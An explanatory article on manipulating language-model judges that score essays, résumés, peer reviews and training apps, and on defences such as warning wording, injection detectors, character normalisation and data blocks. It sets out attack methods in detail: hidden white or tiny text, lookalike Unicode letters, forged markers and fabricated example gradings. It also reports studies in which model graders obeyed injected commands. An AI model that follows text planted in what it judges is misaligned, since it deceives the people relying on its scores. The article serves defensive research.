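# Preventing users from manipulating scores given by language models: structural defences and prompt instructions

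## How a user can change a score that a model gives

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now grade essays, screen job applications, review scientific papers and award points in games and training software. A developer gives the model the work to judge, describes what good work looks like, and asks for a number or a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). It is cheap and can be used on open-ended writing that older marking software could not handle. Its weakness, which multiple-choice marking does not share, is that the person who gains from a high score usually writes part of the text that the model reads before scoring.

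Some users try to raise the score that a model gives. Developers respond by adding warnings to the model's instructions, restricting what the model receives or can return, or moving part of the scoring into ordinary software. The effect of each measure depends on where in the system it acts, so it helps to follow one submission from start to finish.

### The path of a submission

In an invented app for practising negotiation, a learner plays a seller and has ten turns with a simulated customer. On each turn, a language model returns the customer's reply and a score for the learner's negotiating. The developer prompts the model to give a score from 0 to 10, so a perfect session earns 100 points, and the pass mark is 60. If the learner's employer wants to see a pass before the learner deals with real customers, the learner has a reason to cheat.

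The path begins with *user text*, which is any part of the model's input that comes from the person who benefits from the score. In the app this is the learner's side of the conversation; in recruitment it is the résumé, including any words that a human reader cannot see. Ordinary software then joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into a single text, the *assembled prompt*. The *scoring model*, which is the language model whose output decides or contributes to the score, processes this prompt and writes an answer. The software stores the answer as an *output record*, which in the app has one field for the customer's reply and another for the points. The points field is a *score field*, which means the software reads its value as the score or as a change to the score. The *scoring code*, which is deterministic software, then turns recorded facts or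 model judgments into the final score. In the app it adds up ten numbers and compares the total with 60. That comparison determines the consequence, which in other systems might be a grade, a job interview or a place in a ranking.

The learner cannot change the scoring code, but the code adds up whatever numbers the model produces, so a learner who can influence those numbers can change the result. If the code does not check the size of each number, a single answer with 60 in the score field passes the learner immediately. The app also resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, so a manipulative message from turn one has had ten chances to work by turn ten.

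### Instructions and evidence in one sequence

Before a model processes a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and lines them up in one sequence. The developer's instructions are tokens in that sequence, and so is the learner's message. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, give a formal description of the scoring step. In slightly simplified notation it is

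S(y | x, C) = f(y, x, C)

Here x is the item to judge, C is the context (the instructions, the scoring criteria and any worked examples), and y is one possible evaluation, such as "7 points". The language model computes the function f over x and C joined together. The judge returns the y with the highest S.

Nothing in this formula gives C priority over x, and a change to either can alter the value of every possible score. A developer changes C by adding a scoring rule, while a learner can change x by typing a sentence that looks like one. Whether the model treats that sentence as a rule depends on how it was trained. Chat models receive markers that show which text comes from the developer and which from the user, and companies train the models to give the developer's text priority. This helps, but the priority is a learned tendency, and the markers are themselves only tokens. *Hidden Prompts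 in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that hidden commands become more effective when an author wraps them in imitations of such markers. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin, whose 2026 experiments Search Engine Journal describes, use the term "contextual blindness" for this weakness: when a document contains text meant to direct the model, today's models can't be counted on to tell it apart from the material they should assess.

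Manipulation is harder to prevent in scoring than in other tasks. The developer of an assistant that summarises web pages can treat every page as suspect and remove anything that looks odd, with little loss. The developer of a scoring system has less freedom to do this, because the learner's messages are both the suspect material and the evidence the model has to assess. A good message should raise the score, so a defence has to let the quality of the negotiation count while blocking anything else the learner might write to raise the score.

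### Three routes to a higher score

*Instruction injection* is user text meant to make the model follow a command instead of judging the text. In the app, the learner stops addressing the customer and tells the model to award points. Security researchers usually call this "prompt injection", or "indirect prompt injection" when the command is in a document that someone other than its author gives to the model, such as a manuscript that a reviewer uploads.

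*False-evidence injection*, which some papers call "data injection", supplies invented or concealed facts that raise the score, without giving the model a command. For example, the learner writes that the customer agreed to the full price by telephone that morning. The model has no record of any call, but it may award points for a closed deal. Hidden text in résumés is mostly of this type, since more than 90% of the insertions in one large study reported by Search Engine Journal were blocks of keywords without any explicit instruction.

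*Persuasive wording* changes how a message sounds without adding commands or facts. The learner makes the same offer at the same price, but uses polished, confident language to present it as a generous concession. This route is the hardest to separate from honest work, especially in a negotiation app, where persuasion is part of the skill. Good phrasing deserves points if the developer wants to reward language that would persuade a customer. But if the points are for finding out the customer's budget, and fluent phrasing leads the model to credit a discovery the learner never made, the score is wrong even though every sentence in the message is true.

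Developers need to know which route they face because a defence against one may do nothing against another. A filter that detects commands won't catch a false claim about a telephone call. Checking the call records would expose the claim, but it wouldn't stop a user from influencing the score through tone. People also combine routes, as some did in the following cases.

### Hidden instructions in preprints and in a court filing

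In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them, from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden prompts. AI Incident Database's *'Positive review only'* (2025) holds a copy of the report. Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, which gives the newspaper's count as 17 papers, explains that authors put instructions in white or tiny type that a human reader would miss, in case a reviewer asked a chatbot to assess the paper. The journal *Nature* independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors claimed affiliations with 44 institutions in 11 countries.

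Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, found 18 papers with hidden text and sorted them by what the text asked for. Ten contained a plain command to review the paper favourably. Three addressed the model as a language model and told it to recommend acceptance, citing the paper's supposed merits, and two combined both kinds of text. The remaining three mixed injected instructions with unsupported claims about the paper by laying out an entire review in advance, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

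Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let a machine do their work. Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, and these instructions all did. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning later set a neutral trap. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, they hid text in the papers they sent out for review, instructing any AI system to include telltale phrases in its review. The conference had banned AI reviewing, but the trap still caught about 2% of the authors, who also had to serve as reviewers. So hidden text in a manuscript does reach models, and at least some of them act on it.

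It is not known whether any of the preprint authors gained an acceptance this way. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own trials hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for negative or critical comments. The count of 18 is also a minimum, because an author can hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly. Later cases are consistent with this. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with an instruction inside a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The text box is absent from the journal version. In July 2025 Lin had found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. By November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper over a hidden prompt, and Times Higher Education's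 *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* quotes a notice in which the authors confirm that they put the prompt in their revised manuscript.

On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer in the Connecticut case *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* filed a motion with extra text in white three-point type. The text instructed any AI model that processed the document to agree with the motion, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*. Somebody at the court noticed that the pages had too much white space. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August, in which the judge explained that the filer smuggles in a command so that the system "treats it as though it had come from the system's operator". As a sanction, the plaintiff must now file on paper instead of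 electronically.

This attempt did not change the ruling. The Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, and the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy. When 404 Media gave ChatGPT the motion and asked it to decide, it also ruled against the motion. The case is evidence that people try this, but it does not show how often they succeed. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* describes an earlier case from Brazil. In May 2026, a labour court there ruled against attorneys who had hidden similar text to manipulate the court's AI docketing tool.

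In all these cases the authors hid their text because a person might look at the page, and human readers did expose several of them. The negotiation app has no such reader, so its learner can type a command in plain view. Unless someone later reads the transcripts, only the design of the system can stop that command from affecting the score.

### The test that separates two kinds of defence

A *prompt instruction* is a defence written in the prompt, such as telling the model to ignore commands inside an answer. A *structural defence* limits what the model can receive, return or change, and the limit holds even if the model ignores its instructions and does whatever the user wants.

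Suppose no turn in the app may earn more than 10 points. If this rule is only a sentence in the prompt, a model under the learner's control can still return 60. If the scoring code rejects every number above 10, the limit holds no matter what the model returns. The learner can still pass, though, because the model can give 10 points on each of the ten turns, and six such turns are enough. A cap of 5 would hold a fully controlled model to 50 points, below the pass mark, but then no honest learner could pass either. Because a limit enforced in code can still give little protection, the developer also has to work out the highest score that a fully controlled model could produce within the limit, and whether that score is enough to bring the user the benefit.

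The test assumes the worst about how easily users can sway a model. This is reasonable because the developer writes the prompt instruction once, before seeing any user's messages, while a learner who can repeat the session may try one message after another and needs only one that works. The assumption also spares the developer from having to predict whether users will try commands, false claims or persuasive wording, since all of these act on the score through the model's answer. Real models can be harder to sway than the test assumes. ChatGPT's answer, for example, did not favour the Connecticut plaintiff. A prompt instruction takes little effort to write, and one that fails the test may still defeat most of the attempts that users actually make, though how much protection it gives in practice has to be measured.

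### Measuring a manipulation

Two figures describe how well a manipulation works. The *attack success rate* is the share of manipulated submissions that score higher than the same submissions without the manipulation. The *average score increase* is the mean rise that the manipulation causes, as a fraction of the scoring scale, which allows a comparison between a ten-point review form and a 100-point course. Suppose that a tester scores ten sessions from the app twice, with and without a manipulative message. Six gain 30 points each and four do not change:

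- Attack success rate: 6 / 10 = 60%.
- Average score increase: (6 × 30 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 18 points, and 18 / 100 = 0.18.

The success rate counts a rise of one point the same as a rise of forty, so a manipulation can have a high success rate but barely change scores. The average doesn't distinguish a few very large gains from a small gain in every session. Neither figure measures how many learners passed who should have failed. A rise from 58 points to 61 takes a learner past the pass mark, but a rise from 20 to 50 does not.

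## Telling the model to ignore manipulation

The developer of the negotiation app can respond to cheating in an afternoon by adding a few sentences to the prompt. The new text tells the model to treat the learner's messages as material for judging and to disregard any command inside them. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a study of how well model judges withstand attacks, writes this kind of defence as

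P′ = P ⊕ a

Here P is the original judging prompt, a is the defensive text, and ⊕ joins the two. The defence changes only the prompt, so how much it helps depends on how reliably the model follows the added text when the learner has written something to manipulate the score.

### What the instructions contain and where they go

*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) presents four such instructions, written for an automatic grading system at Michigan State University. The grading prompt contains, in order, the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the rubric, which describes what earns each score.

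The *trust boundary* comes before the student's answer. It puts markers around the answer and tells the model to treat everything between them as untrusted, ignoring any rubric, role or command there. The *content check* comes immediately after the answer and lists tricks to look for, such as announced scores, fake rubrics, appeals to authority, disguised text and forged markers. It tells the model to silently discard any it finds and grade the rest. The *final constraint* ends the prompt by repeating that only the official rubric counts, restricting the output to the valid range of scores, and assigning the lowest score to an answer that is empty or purely manipulative. The fourth instruction combines all three.

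Other researchers use different names for similar wording. In *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), which tests defences on tasks such as spam detection, an "instruction" is an explicit warning about injected text, a "reminder" is a shorter caution, and a "sandwich" encloses the input in markers and repeats the task after it. *RAISED* (2026) describes a version of the sandwich for systems that keep receiving outside text. The software repeats the original task after each new piece, so the model always reads the trusted words last before it writes. In the negotiation app, the software would repeat the scoring task after each of the learner's ten messages.

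A warning before the answer can influence how the model processes it, and a reminder after the answer is close to the point where the model produces the score. A developer can use both, but some of the wording needs care because a content check copied from a school grading system could penalise legitimate answers. A learner in the app might honestly write "my manager has authorised ten per cent off", which looks like an appeal to authority, or tell the customer to sign today, which is a command.

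### The Michigan State grading study

Li and colleagues used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Most questions were worth three or four points. GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, graded the answers with and without manipulation. The models graded every answer five times to reduce the effect of random variation.

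The imagined cheat is an ordinary student in an exam. This student submits once, doesn't know which model does the grading, and hasn't seen the rubric or the questions beforehand. The manipulation therefore has to be a single piece of text that works on any question. Li and colleagues tried three families:

- *Handwritten commands* claim, for example, that the rubric has changed, or give the model the role of a lenient teacher. Li and colleagues wrote five of these.
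- *Refined strings* come from a second language model, which writes a manipulation, sees how far it raised the scores on a set of practice answers, and tries to improve it over several rounds.
- *Fabricated examples* are 32 invented gradings in front of the student's answer. Each awards full marks, whatever the quality of the answer, and supplies a justification.

In many grading systems, the developer includes sample gradings to show the model how strict to be. The student's fabricated examples imitate these samples and shift the model's standard for a full-mark answer without containing any command.

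Without any defence, the mean attack success rate was 56.9%. Fabricated examples were the most effective type of attack overall. The refined strings were weaker and less consistent than the handwritten commands. Li and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, since the attacking model received only a score and no explanation of why an attempt failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model. Handwritten commands and refined strings each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time on every question set, although fabricated examples worked on it too.

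The following success rates remained after Li and colleagues added preventive instructions:

| Grading model | Handwritten commands | Refined strings | Fabricated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 41% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 26% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 20% | 73% |

The average of these fifteen figures is about 44%, so the instructions removed roughly a quarter of the successes. The benefit varied by model and type of attack. For handwritten commands, the average success rate across the four question sets fell from about 88% to 56% for Gemini 3 Flash and from about 60% to 23% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 100% to 95% for Llama-3.1-8B. Fabricated examples succeeded against Qwen3-4B about 85% of the time before the instructions and 84% after them. Li and colleagues report clear overall drops for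 handwritten commands and fabricated examples, but not for refined strings.

The gains varied in size as well. Refined strings still worked on GPT-5-mini in 41% of cases, but they raised the average score by only 0.05, about a sixth of a point on a three-point question. Handwritten commands raised Gemini 3 Flash's average score by 0.32, almost a full point on the same question, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.03. Some of the recorded successes may be due to chance, because a model can give the same answer different scores on different runs. Refined strings raised 20% of Llama-3.1-8B's scores but lowered its average.

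To check the effect on honest students, Li and colleagues graded unmanipulated answers with and without the instructions. The mean absolute difference in scores was always below 1%. Adding the wording to a school grading prompt therefore changes honest students' scores very little, at least on average.

### Why the warning before the answer may work better

Li and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B's *attention weights* while it graded. These weights measure how much information a model draws from each earlier token when it processes a new one. When a handwritten command was added to a student's answer, the command received more attention than the rubric, and attention to the rubric fell. When the prompt included an instruction to ignore manipulation, the rubric again received more attention than the command, though the command still received about as much as other parts of the answer.

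Of the three separate instructions, the trust boundary reduced attention to the injected text the most, by 54.5%, compared with about 32% for the final constraint and about 28% for the content check. The final constraint itself received the most attention, at about 0.090 against 0.073 for the trust boundary, so the difference can't come simply from the defence drawing attention away from the attack.

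Li and colleagues prefer to explain this by position and framing. The trust boundary comes before the student's text and presents what follows as data, while the other two arrive after the model has already processed the injected command. This fits how such models work, because each token's internal representation depends only on the tokens up to that point. A warning that comes first can therefore change how the model represents the student's words, while a later one can only affect how the model uses those representations when it writes the score.

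This mechanism is plausible, but the measurements are weak evidence for it. They come from one model with four billion parameters and one type of attack, and they average over all of the model's layers. The instructions also differed in both wording and position, so the measurements can't separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would put the same words in each position and compare the scores. Attention weights are also unreliable evidence of cause, because a token can receive a lot of attention and hardly affect the output, or receive little and change it substantially. Still, the finding gives developers a reason to put a warning before the user text as well as after it, and then test whether the scores improve.

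### Other tests of wording on model judges

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested a grading prompt that had no protective wording. They took 100 ninth-grade essays from an Estonian trial exam and added to each a sentence that claimed to override the grading instructions. GPT-4.1 then awarded an average of 6.43 more points out of 27, and every essay gained between 2 and 16 points. Karjus and colleagues suggest telling the model not to treat imperative language in an essay as an instruction, but they did not test this.

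Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's robustness to manipulation, even when they aren't meant as a defence. The review by Al Masoud and colleagues cites a benchmark of 15 attack methods and 12 models in which the choice of prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A developer who adds a warning also changes the template, so a single before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. Part of any improvement may come from the new layout and could vanish when the developer next edits the prompt.

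*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) examines models that judge whether a passage answers a search query. It tests a more carefully worded prompt for GPT-4o and classifiers trained to spot inserted text. All of these defences had difficulty detecting the insertions, even when they only had to find sentences that might be hateful. Such sentences may not contain a command, so a warning about commands can miss them.

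### A separate model that looks for attacks

A developer can have another program inspect the user text before it is scored, instead of instructing the scoring model to ignore manipulation. This detector gives each submission a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. Li and colleagues tested several detectors on the same student answers. The best was PIGuard, a model trained to recognise prompt injection, which caught 94% of the answers with handwritten commands, 88% of those with refined strings and 78% of those with fabricated examples.

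The other detectors were much less dependable. A version of OpenAI's open model that follows a written detection policy caught 96% of the handwritten commands but only 7% of the refined strings and 3% of the fabricated examples. Llama-Guard, a general safety filter, caught nothing in almost every condition. Even PIGuard's detection rate varied by subject. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, it caught 96% of the fabricated examples in chemistry answers but only 51% in earth science.

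Li and colleagues then compared the PIGuard detector with the preventive instructions. With PIGuard, handwritten commands succeeded 1% to 22% of the time, refined strings 1% to 17%, and fabricated examples 15% to 23%, depending on the grading model. The average success rate over all fifteen combinations of attack and grading model was about 11%, compared with 44% for the instructions.

That comparison favours the detector, because Li and colleagues assumed that every flagged answer recovers the score it would have received without the manipulation. That score isn't available in a real system, which could instead send the answer to a teacher or try to cut out the injected text and grade the rest. Rejecting the answer is simpler but harms honest students flagged by mistake. In the negotiation app, asking the learner to rephrase a flagged message would be kinder, but it would also show cheats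 which messages get caught. Instructions avoid this extra work because the model still scores every answer.

False alarms were rare in the study, at roughly 4 in every 1,000 honest answers for the handwritten-command test, but they make up a larger share of flagged answers when few people cheat. If 100 of 10,000 students add a handwritten command, a detector with these error rates flags 94 of them and about 40 honest students, so nearly a third of those flagged are honest. The detector looks far more trustworthy in the study because about half of the answers tested were manipulated.

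### How detectors behave on other kinds of text

A detector that raises few false alarms on student answers may raise many on other kinds of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how often detectors flagged harmless outputs from software tools, such as the text an AI agent receives when it looks up a booking or changes a password. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them in one benchmark and would have stopped about 60% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in that benchmark and 66.9% in another. Some detectors in the comparison raised almost no false alarms. A developer therefore has to test a detector on ordinary submissions to the system it will protect, which for the negotiation app are sales conversations full of requests and demands.

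Subject matter can also cause false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found wrongful blocking not only in artificial test sets but also among harmless prompts from public collections about topics close to security. A student's essay about prompt injection for a computing course could easily be blocked for the same reason.

Good test results can also come from the wrong clues. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They found that position in the conversation and text length alone were enough to do well on the standard test. Standard probes flagged 41–80% of conversations that contained no injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 4–27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, their probe still caught a median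 of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, its false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks it caught varied with the model and the threshold.

Some filters edit the text instead of rejecting it. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected content before the judge sees the passage. An injected English command raised the share of passages that GPT-OSS-20B wrongly called relevant from about 20% to 69%, and the filter lowered it to 25%. Results were similar for commands in the other seven languages. The filter was less effective against keywords and distracting passages, because they resemble normal writing. It also sometimes removed or altered legitimate text in passages with no injected content,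 which in a scoring system would mean deleting part of the work being assessed.

A filter can also match fixed phrases without using a model. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, describe one that removes common forms of injected commands or replaces them with neutral wording. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack that searched automatically for effective wording still succeeded against pattern filtering on model judges in 63.7% of cases. A fixed list also has to cover every language the scoring model can process, which Vo and colleagues consider impractical.

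A model may follow an injected command even when it can recognise the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compares how fifteen models classified web pages with how they behaved when carrying out a task on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected command, it also flagged the page as an attack in the separate classification test. Web browsing is a different task from scoring, but the result casts some doubt on the content check, which relies on a single model to recognise a manipulation and remain unaffected by it in the same pass. It also gives some support to running detection as a separate step, so that ordinary software can act on the verdict before any scoring.

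### The argument that no wording can guarantee separation

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, June 2026) argues that this problem has no complete solution inside current models. A shared-embedding model turns every token into a list of numbers by the same rule, whoever wrote it, so the word "award" starts as the same list in the developer's rubric and in a learner's message.

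Their argument concerns what they call control decisions: whether to refuse a request, use a tool, route a task or write to memory. They want these decisions to depend on what the user's text means and not on how the user happens to encode it. If s is the developer's instruction, and u and u′ are two user texts with the same relevant meaning, then the model should satisfy

control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

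for every such pair. Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request in plain English but carries it out when the user adds a meaningless string of characters. The meaning hasn't changed and the decision has, so the model violates the condition.

The proof starts with the problem of recovering who wrote what. If a classifier sees only an internal representation, and trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is

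error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Pant and colleagues also point out that user text has to enter the computation that produces the decision, since a model that ignored it would be useless. Finally, they argue that correct behaviour on the training examples can't guarantee correct behaviour on all other inputs, because training covers a finite number of phrasings and a user can express the same meaning in a practically unlimited number of ways, through paraphrase, translation or odd characters.

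The conclusion depends on trusted and untrusted text passing through the same internal computation, with no permanent label that a user cannot forge, and on the control decision coming out of that computation. Pant and colleagues also assume that the representations of the two kinds of text still overlap deep inside the model. Raw tokens clearly overlap, since 62–82% of the vocabulary in a collection of developers' prompts also appeared in user messages. For the deeper layers, they measured a statistical distance in Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 and then fell to 0.76 near the output. These distances show that the model partly distinguishes the two kinds of text, but they do not prove overlap, because two completely separate distributions can still have a moderate distance on this measure.

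The theorem does not apply to models that process instructions and data separately, models with permanent labels on each token, or systems in which outside software makes the control decision. Adding words to the prompt does not create any of these. Adding markers doesn't either, because a student can forge them.

The paper's list of control decisions does not include scores. The condition could easily be extended to require the same score for two equally good answers, however they are presented, but that would solve only part of the problem. A false claim about a telephone call changes the meaning of the learner's message, so a model could satisfy the extended condition and still award points for an invented deal.

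The theorem also doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. If the total variation distance were 0.98, the classifier in the formula would be wrong 1% of the time, and at 0.2 it would be wrong 40% of the time. These are errors in identifying the source of a text, and they may not change a decision. The training argument shows that nobody can guarantee how the model will behave on unseen texts, but it doesn't show that any particular text will make the model fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two models, both models refused every time, although the length and framing of their replies changed.

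### What the instructions are worth to a developer

Prompt instructions don't require training, a second model or a procedure for disputed cases, and going by the Michigan State figures, they seem to barely change the scores of honest submissions. Many people who try to cheat will copy a simple command from the internet, and on several models the instructions made such commands noticeably less effective. The instructions are worth including because they take little effort and stop some attacks, even if perfect prevention is provably impossible.

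There is also some evidence that more capable models resist manipulation better. Maloyan and Namiot found that Gemma-3-4B, the smaller of two related Google models, was easier to manipulate than larger models, with a mean attack success rate of 65.9%. In the Michigan State study, the commercial models were generally more resistant than the open ones before any defence was added. But more capable models are not always more resistant. With instructions in place, handwritten commands worked less than half as often on the small Qwen3-4B as on GPT-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best results with instructions, but its success rates were already low without them, so its resistance probably comes mostly from its training. Changing models may therefore raise or lower resistance more than any rewording of the instructions would.

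The more often a user can try, the more protection is needed. A student who adds a handwritten command to one exam answer marked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 has about a 3% chance of a higher mark. The negotiation app accepts ten messages in a session. If a learner made ten different attempts, each with an independent 3% chance of raising the score, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Real attempts are not independent, and a learner who notices what nearly worked can do better than this.

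## Keeping user text apart from instructions

A warning leaves the manipulative text in the prompt and relies on the model to resist it. While assembling the prompt, ordinary software can extract the text that a human reader would see, normalise the characters, remove any copies of the developer's reserved markers, and put the rest in a marked data block. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes open-source software that does all this for résumés.

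### Extracting the visible text

A file can contain text that never appears on the page. A PDF, for example, holds both instructions for drawing the page and text that software can search and copy, and the two need not match. For *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two algebra quizzes that looked identical in print. Each showed five questions and an optional challenge. The second PDF also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, an instruction for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. Howard gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

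Both assistants solved the sixth problem. Neither followed the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity, and Codex's output included a note that it treated text addressed to AI as content and not as instructions. Howard ran each assistant only once on each quiz, which is too few runs to estimate a failure rate, but the results suggest why resisting commands isn't enough. The assistants did the extra work because the sixth problem looked like part of the quiz. A hidden list of skills in a résumé can affect a score in the same way, and most hidden text in résumés is of this kind.

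ResumeShield's first step keeps only what a web browser would display. It discards text in the background colour, text of zero size and text positioned off the page, along with comments and metadata. The step doesn't depend on what the text says, so it removes hidden lists of skills as well as hidden commands. A data block doesn't protect against hidden lists of skills, because a model that treats everything in the block as data will still count the skills as evidence.

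Deciding what a reader can see is the hard part. In the preprint that Retraction Watch describes, the tiny instruction matched the colour of a graph, so a rule that looks for white text would miss it. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found it by searching the PDF for a word that such commands often contain and then zooming in. ResumeShield's first version doesn't read PDF or word-processor files, though many people submit résumés and manuscripts in these formats. Barach notes that text in these files can also be hidden in other places, such as behind an image or outside the page area.

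Hidden text is also weak evidence of who put it there. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid text in papers to catch reviewers who used chatbots, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). One reviewer, Sören Auer, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which reveals some of the hidden text. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had hidden the text. Barach recommends that software send suspicious résumés to a person instead of rejecting them, partly because an applicant's template can cause odd formatting.

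In the negotiation app, learners type plain messages with no layout, so this step has little to do unless they can also upload files.

### Normalising characters

Users can also hide phrases from a filter in plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes characters that take up no space on the screen, and letters from different alphabets that look the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". A user can insert the invisible characters or swap the similar letters so that the filter doesn't recognise a phrase. The phrase still looks normal to a person, and a language model can often still read it.

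ResumeShield deletes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with Latin ones. This can damage honest text in other languages. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words, and a Russian name would come out as a mixture of two alphabets. A developer who expects several languages could limit the replacement to words that already mix alphabets, which are rare in ordinary writing.

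After this step, ResumeShield searches for known command phrases and replaces them with a visible note, so a person can check what it removed. Like other phrase filters, it misses paraphrases.

### Reserved markers and the data block

The developer chooses a pair of markers to enclose the user text. Before adding them, the code deletes any copies already in the text. Otherwise the user could type the closing marker, and everything after it would appear to come from the developer.

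The software has to delete these markers after it normalises the text. Otherwise, the search would miss a marker with an invisible character in the middle, and normalisation would then remove that character and leave a working marker. Deleting one marker can also join the text on either side into another, so the code should repeat the deletion until no markers remain.

Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, apply a similar defence in a gateway between an application and its model. The gateway records whether each piece of the prompt comes from the system, the developer, the user or a retrieved document. It removes labels that a user or document uses to imitate a higher-priority source, and it blocks requests that contain forbidden phrases. In a test it cleaned or blocked all 100 attacks and left 50 harmless requests alone, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds.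 Alam and colleagues built the test set themselves and measured what the gateway intercepted, not whether a model behaved correctly. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the gateway would handle a command written in unfamiliar words.

Finally, the code puts the cleaned text between the markers, and the developer states in the instructions that everything between them is untrusted data. But the code doesn't prevent the model from following a command in that text.

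| Step | What the code enforces | What a user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model never receives text that the rules identify as hidden | Hide text in a way the rules miss, or write it openly |
| Normalisation | The text contains none of the listed invisible or lookalike characters | Write a command in ordinary letters |
| Marker removal | The user can't close the data block with a real marker | Write a command inside the block, or imitate a marker |
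| Data block | All the submitted text is between the markers | Influence a model that doesn't respect the markers |

The data block is still a prompt instruction, even though code inserts it. If the model follows instructions in the learner's text anyway, it can return any score it could have returned without the block.

In a conversation, the app resends earlier turns, including the simulated customer's replies, which the model wrote. If the learner persuades the customer to repeat a sentence, the next turn will include the learner's words in one of those replies. The developer has to put the replies in a data block as well, or the learner can get text outside the markers without forging a marker.

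### The ResumeShield experiment

Barach tested the software in September 2026 on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contained an injected command. These résumés delivered the command in nine ways, eight concealed and one in plain view. Half the commands used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases designed to get past the filter. Barach counted an attack as successful if the screener obeyed the command, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the verdict improved to the most favourable class.

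| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Removing command phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden markup | 33.3% |
| All filters, without a data block | 16.7% |
| Data block, without filters | 0% |
| Data block and all filters | 0% |

The make-up of the collection explains the filters' results. Six of the nine delivery methods hid the command in styling, comments or metadata, so removing hidden markup leaves 24 of the 72 manipulated résumés, or 33.3%. The phrase filter then catches the 12 that use familiar wording, leaving 12 paraphrases, or 16.7% of the 72.

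ResumeShield also has a detector that flags suspicious résumés for a person to review. It flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés and none of the 32 honest ones. The four it missed were all paraphrases in visible text. It caught the other eight of the 12 that got past the filters, because their odd characters were suspicious whatever the words meant. Barach describes this as a dilemma for the applicant, who can avoid the detector only by leaving the command where a recruiter might read it. The learner in the negotiation app doesn't face this dilemma, because nobody reads the conversation.

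No language model took part in the main experiment. A short program played the screener, and its algorithm explains the zeros in the table:

1. It separates the prompt into the developer's marked instructions, the candidate's marked data and whatever is left over.
2. It searches only the leftover text for commands.
3. If it finds one, it awards 100 points and advances the candidate.
4. Otherwise it scores the candidate's data on merit.

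With a data block, the whole résumé is in the marked data, which the program never checks for commands, so no command there can succeed, however the applicant words it. The 100% figure without a defence also comes from the program's design, because the program then treats the résumé as leftover text and follows every command it recognises.

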